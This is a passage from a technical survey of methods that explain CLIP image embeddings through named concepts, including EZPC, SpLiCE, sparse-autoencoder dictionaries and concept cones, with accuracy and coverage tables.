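The total score equals v AAᵀ tᵀ, whereas CLIP's own score is v tᵀ. Training therefore has to make AAᵀ behave like an identity matrix, at least for ranking labels. Plain word embeddings don't do this because they are too similar to each other. The 4,751 concept phrases that Ozdemir and colleagues used have an average cosine similarity of 0.69, so their shared component dominates AAᵀ and obscures the differences between labels. When A contained the original phrase embeddings, accuracy was 1.3% on the 80 ImageNet classes set aside for training and zero on the other 20.

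EZPC starts from these embeddings and minimizes two losses. A reconstruction loss makes EZPC's label probabilities match CLIP's, and a matching loss keeps the columns of A close to the original phrases. Only A changes during training, which takes 10,000 steps and uses image embeddings from 80% of the classes.

The matching loss is necessary because CLIP's scores alone don't determine what the concepts are. If R is any rotation of the concept space, AR gives the same scores as A, since (AR)(AR)ᵀ = AAᵀ. But each column of AR is a mixture of the old concepts, so the old names no longer apply. With the reconstruction loss alone, accuracy on the 100 ImageNet classes was the same as CLIP's, at 69.3%. Adding the matching loss to keep the names tied to their phrases lowered accuracy only slightly, to 68.2%.

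The columns are tied fairly loosely to their original phrases, though. After training, the cosine similarity between a column and its phrase averaged 0.65, with a standard deviation of 0.036. Because the columns moved by similar amounts, much of the change may be a shift they all share, which would distort the differences between concepts less than separate shifts would. Ozdemir and colleagues found that giving the reconstruction loss 100 times its usual weight brought unrelated concepts into the top ten.

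EZPC's accuracy is close to CLIP's on most datasets. As before, accuracy here is the harmonic mean over the classes used in training and the rest:

| Dataset | CLIP | EZPC | Same label as CLIP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-100 | 40.8% | 40.3% | 80.3% |
| 100 ImageNet classes | 69.3% | 68.2% | 92.9% |
| CUB birds | 47.4% | 46.5% | 84.0% |
| ImageNet | 53.0% | 48.1% | 72.4% |
| Places365 | 36.2% | 35.2% | 79.9% |

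The mapping also transfers well. A version trained on 100 ImageNet classes scored 36.3% on CIFAR-100 and 46.1% on the birds, compared with 38.7% and 47.1% for CLIP. But a mapping that approximates the identity should work on new images whether or not its concepts describe them, so good transfer is weak evidence that the explanations are good.

Those explanations are far from sparse. On average, 490 concepts per image contributed more than 0.01 to the score, although the median was 190. Ozdemir and colleagues argue that sparsity isn't necessary, because a reader can look at the strongest concepts. To test this, they removed the ten strongest concepts from the score, which changed the label for 16.9% of 5,000 images. Removing ten random concepts changed it for 1.4%. The ranking is therefore informative, but a list of ten concepts doesn't fully explain the prediction, because the remaining concepts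 still produced the same label for 83% of images.

Some of the concepts describe the label rather than the picture. For a CIFAR-100 image labelled "sea", the top ten included a hammock and a paddleboard that weren't in the picture. For the cardinal, they included "a pack of dholes" (wild dogs), which has no obvious connection to the label or the picture.

EZPC is fast because it needs only one matrix multiplication. On an H100 graphics processor, CLIP alone took 5.8 milliseconds per image and EZPC took 5.9, while SpLiCE took 339 and the zero-shot concept bottleneck took 542. The optimization itself probably takes less time than these figures suggest. SpLiCE's decomposition step took only 4.5 milliseconds, so together with CLIP it should take about 10. Most of the 339 milliseconds must come from another part of the pipeline, and better code might avoid that delay.

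### Finding the directions first and naming them later

A sparse autoencoder, like the one in ConceptScope, learns its dictionary without using any words. It computes the weights as w = ReLU(W_E z), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and reconstructs the embedding as Dw. Training adjusts the matrices W_E and D to minimize

‖Dw − z‖² + λ‖w‖₁.

This objective is almost the same as SpLiCE's, except that D is learned and a single matrix multiplication replaces the search for the best weights.

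*Discover-then-Name* (Rao et al., 2024) trains a sparse autoencoder on CLIP embeddings of a large image collection such as CC3M, then names each column of D after the most similar word in a list of about 20,000. Every task uses the same autoencoder and needs only a new linear classifier trained on the weights.

Papadimitriou and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-Language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained sparse autoencoders on the embeddings of CLIP and three similar models. The autoencoders reconstructed them better than other linear methods while staying sparse. When the researchers retrained the autoencoders, the frequently used directions were stable, but rare and specific ones often changed.

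Learned directions should reconstruct image embeddings better, because training can adjust them to fit the images. SpLiCE can't adjust its "cat" vector, even if another direction would fit photographs of cats better. But SpLiCE's names are exact, in the sense that the "cat" vector is CLIP's embedding of the word "cat" after centering. An autoencoder's direction is named after the most similar word, even when no word describes it well, and two different directions can get the same name.

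For example, let "cat" be (1, 0), and suppose an autoencoder has learned the directions (0.8, 0.6) for cats indoors and (0.8, −0.6) for cats outdoors. Both have a cosine similarity of 0.8 with "cat", so both may get that name. A reader would then see "cat" twice and miss the difference between indoors and outdoors. Neither direction equals "cat", but 0.625 times their sum does.

### Which vectors a dictionary can reach

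*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) compares dictionaries by their concept cones. A dictionary's cone is the set of all nonnegative weighted sums of its vectors. In two dimensions, the cone of the indoor-cat and outdoor-cat vectors is the wedge between them, which contains "cat" but not (0, 1).

To compare a learned dictionary with human concepts, Rocchi and colleagues use directions from a concept bottleneck model that they trained on labelled concepts. They fit each of these directions with the autoencoder's dictionary by solving a nonnegative Lasso, the same problem that SpLiCE solves for images. Coverage is the total squared length of the fits divided by that of the concept directions, so a value near 1 means that the cone contains nearly all of them. A second measure, R², shows how well the autoencoder's weights predict the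 concept scores across images. They repeated both measurements with untrained autoencoders as a control:

| Network and images | Coverage, trained | Coverage, random | R², trained | R², random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50, CUB birds | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.20 |
| DINOv2, ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.27 |

The random dictionaries reach far more of the human concepts, although their weights predict those concepts less well. Wendel's theorem explains why a random cone can be so large. With twice as many random directions as dimensions, the ratio in these experiments, there is about an even chance that nonnegative sums can produce every vector in the space. With 15,000 random directions in 512 dimensions, it is practically certain. Training, however, concentrates the directions where the network's activations lie, which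 can make the cone much smaller.

Similarly, the cone of SpLiCE's dictionary is almost certainly the entire space because of the centering, so it contains every image embedding but also every vector of random noise. GRACE's formula doesn't include centering, so its words have a narrow cone. The rotation can turn this cone towards the image embeddings but can't widen it.

The size of the cone is therefore a poor measure of a dictionary's quality. A readable description depends on which vectors the dictionary can approximate with only a few directions, and on whether those directions mean what their names suggest. Training places a sparse autoencoder's directions near the data, which helps it approximate vectors with only a few of them, but word directions are more likely to match their names.

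On the second count, Rocchi and colleagues matched each image's 20 most active autoencoder directions to human concepts and compared them with the 20 most active concepts in the bottleneck model. The F1 score was between 0.09 and 0.17 for the trained autoencoders in their main test. Together with the high R², these low scores suggest that the autoencoders contain much of the information in the human concepts but spread it over many directions, so a name for a single direction can be misleading.

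The results also depend heavily on the settings. For the ViT-B/16 network on ImageNet, increasing the share of directions allowed to be active from 0.12% to 10% raised coverage from 0.01 to 0.96, but lowered the average correlation between the learned directions and their closest human concepts from 0.09 to 0.07. None of these experiments used CLIP, and their reference concepts came from labels rather than word embeddings, so the numbers can't be applied to SpLiCE. A similar test on CLIP could use its word embeddings as the reference.

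### The methods side by side

The accuracy column in this table gives each method's ImageNet accuracy as a share of CLIP's. The figures come from different versions of CLIP and, for SCoCCA, from 500 classes instead of 1,000, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Method | Training needed | Source of the names | Concepts per image | Share of accuracy kept | Use on new domains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
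| SpLiCE | None | Fixed list of words from web captions | 10 to 30 recommended | 57% to 69% in later tests | Needs a suitable vocabulary and image average |
| Zero-shot concept bottleneck | None | Bank of up to 5.12 million phrases | Over 200 | 87% with ResNet-50; 101% in the original tests | Needs a suitable phrase bank |
| SCoCCA | Closed-form calculation on paired data | Class names, matched through labelled images | About 250 of 500 | 95% to 99% | Needs labelled images to name new concepts |
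| GRACE | Gate and rotation, on ImageNet or video clips | Fixed list of words from captions | No exact zeros | 78% | Kept 77% on food and 51% on flowers without retraining |
| EXPLAIN-R | Surrogate model, plus generated captions | Words in the captions | Limited to words in the captions | 82% | Kept 57% on food and 24% on flowers without retraining |
| EZPC | One matrix, on images from some of the classes | Phrases written by GPT-3 | 490 on average | 91% | Kept 94% on CIFAR-100 and 98% on birds after training on 100 ImageNet classes |
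| Discover-then-Name | Sparse autoencoder on a large image set | Nearest word, chosen after training | Few, depending on the penalty | Not comparable, because it trains a classifier | Reuses the autoencoder but needs a new classifier |
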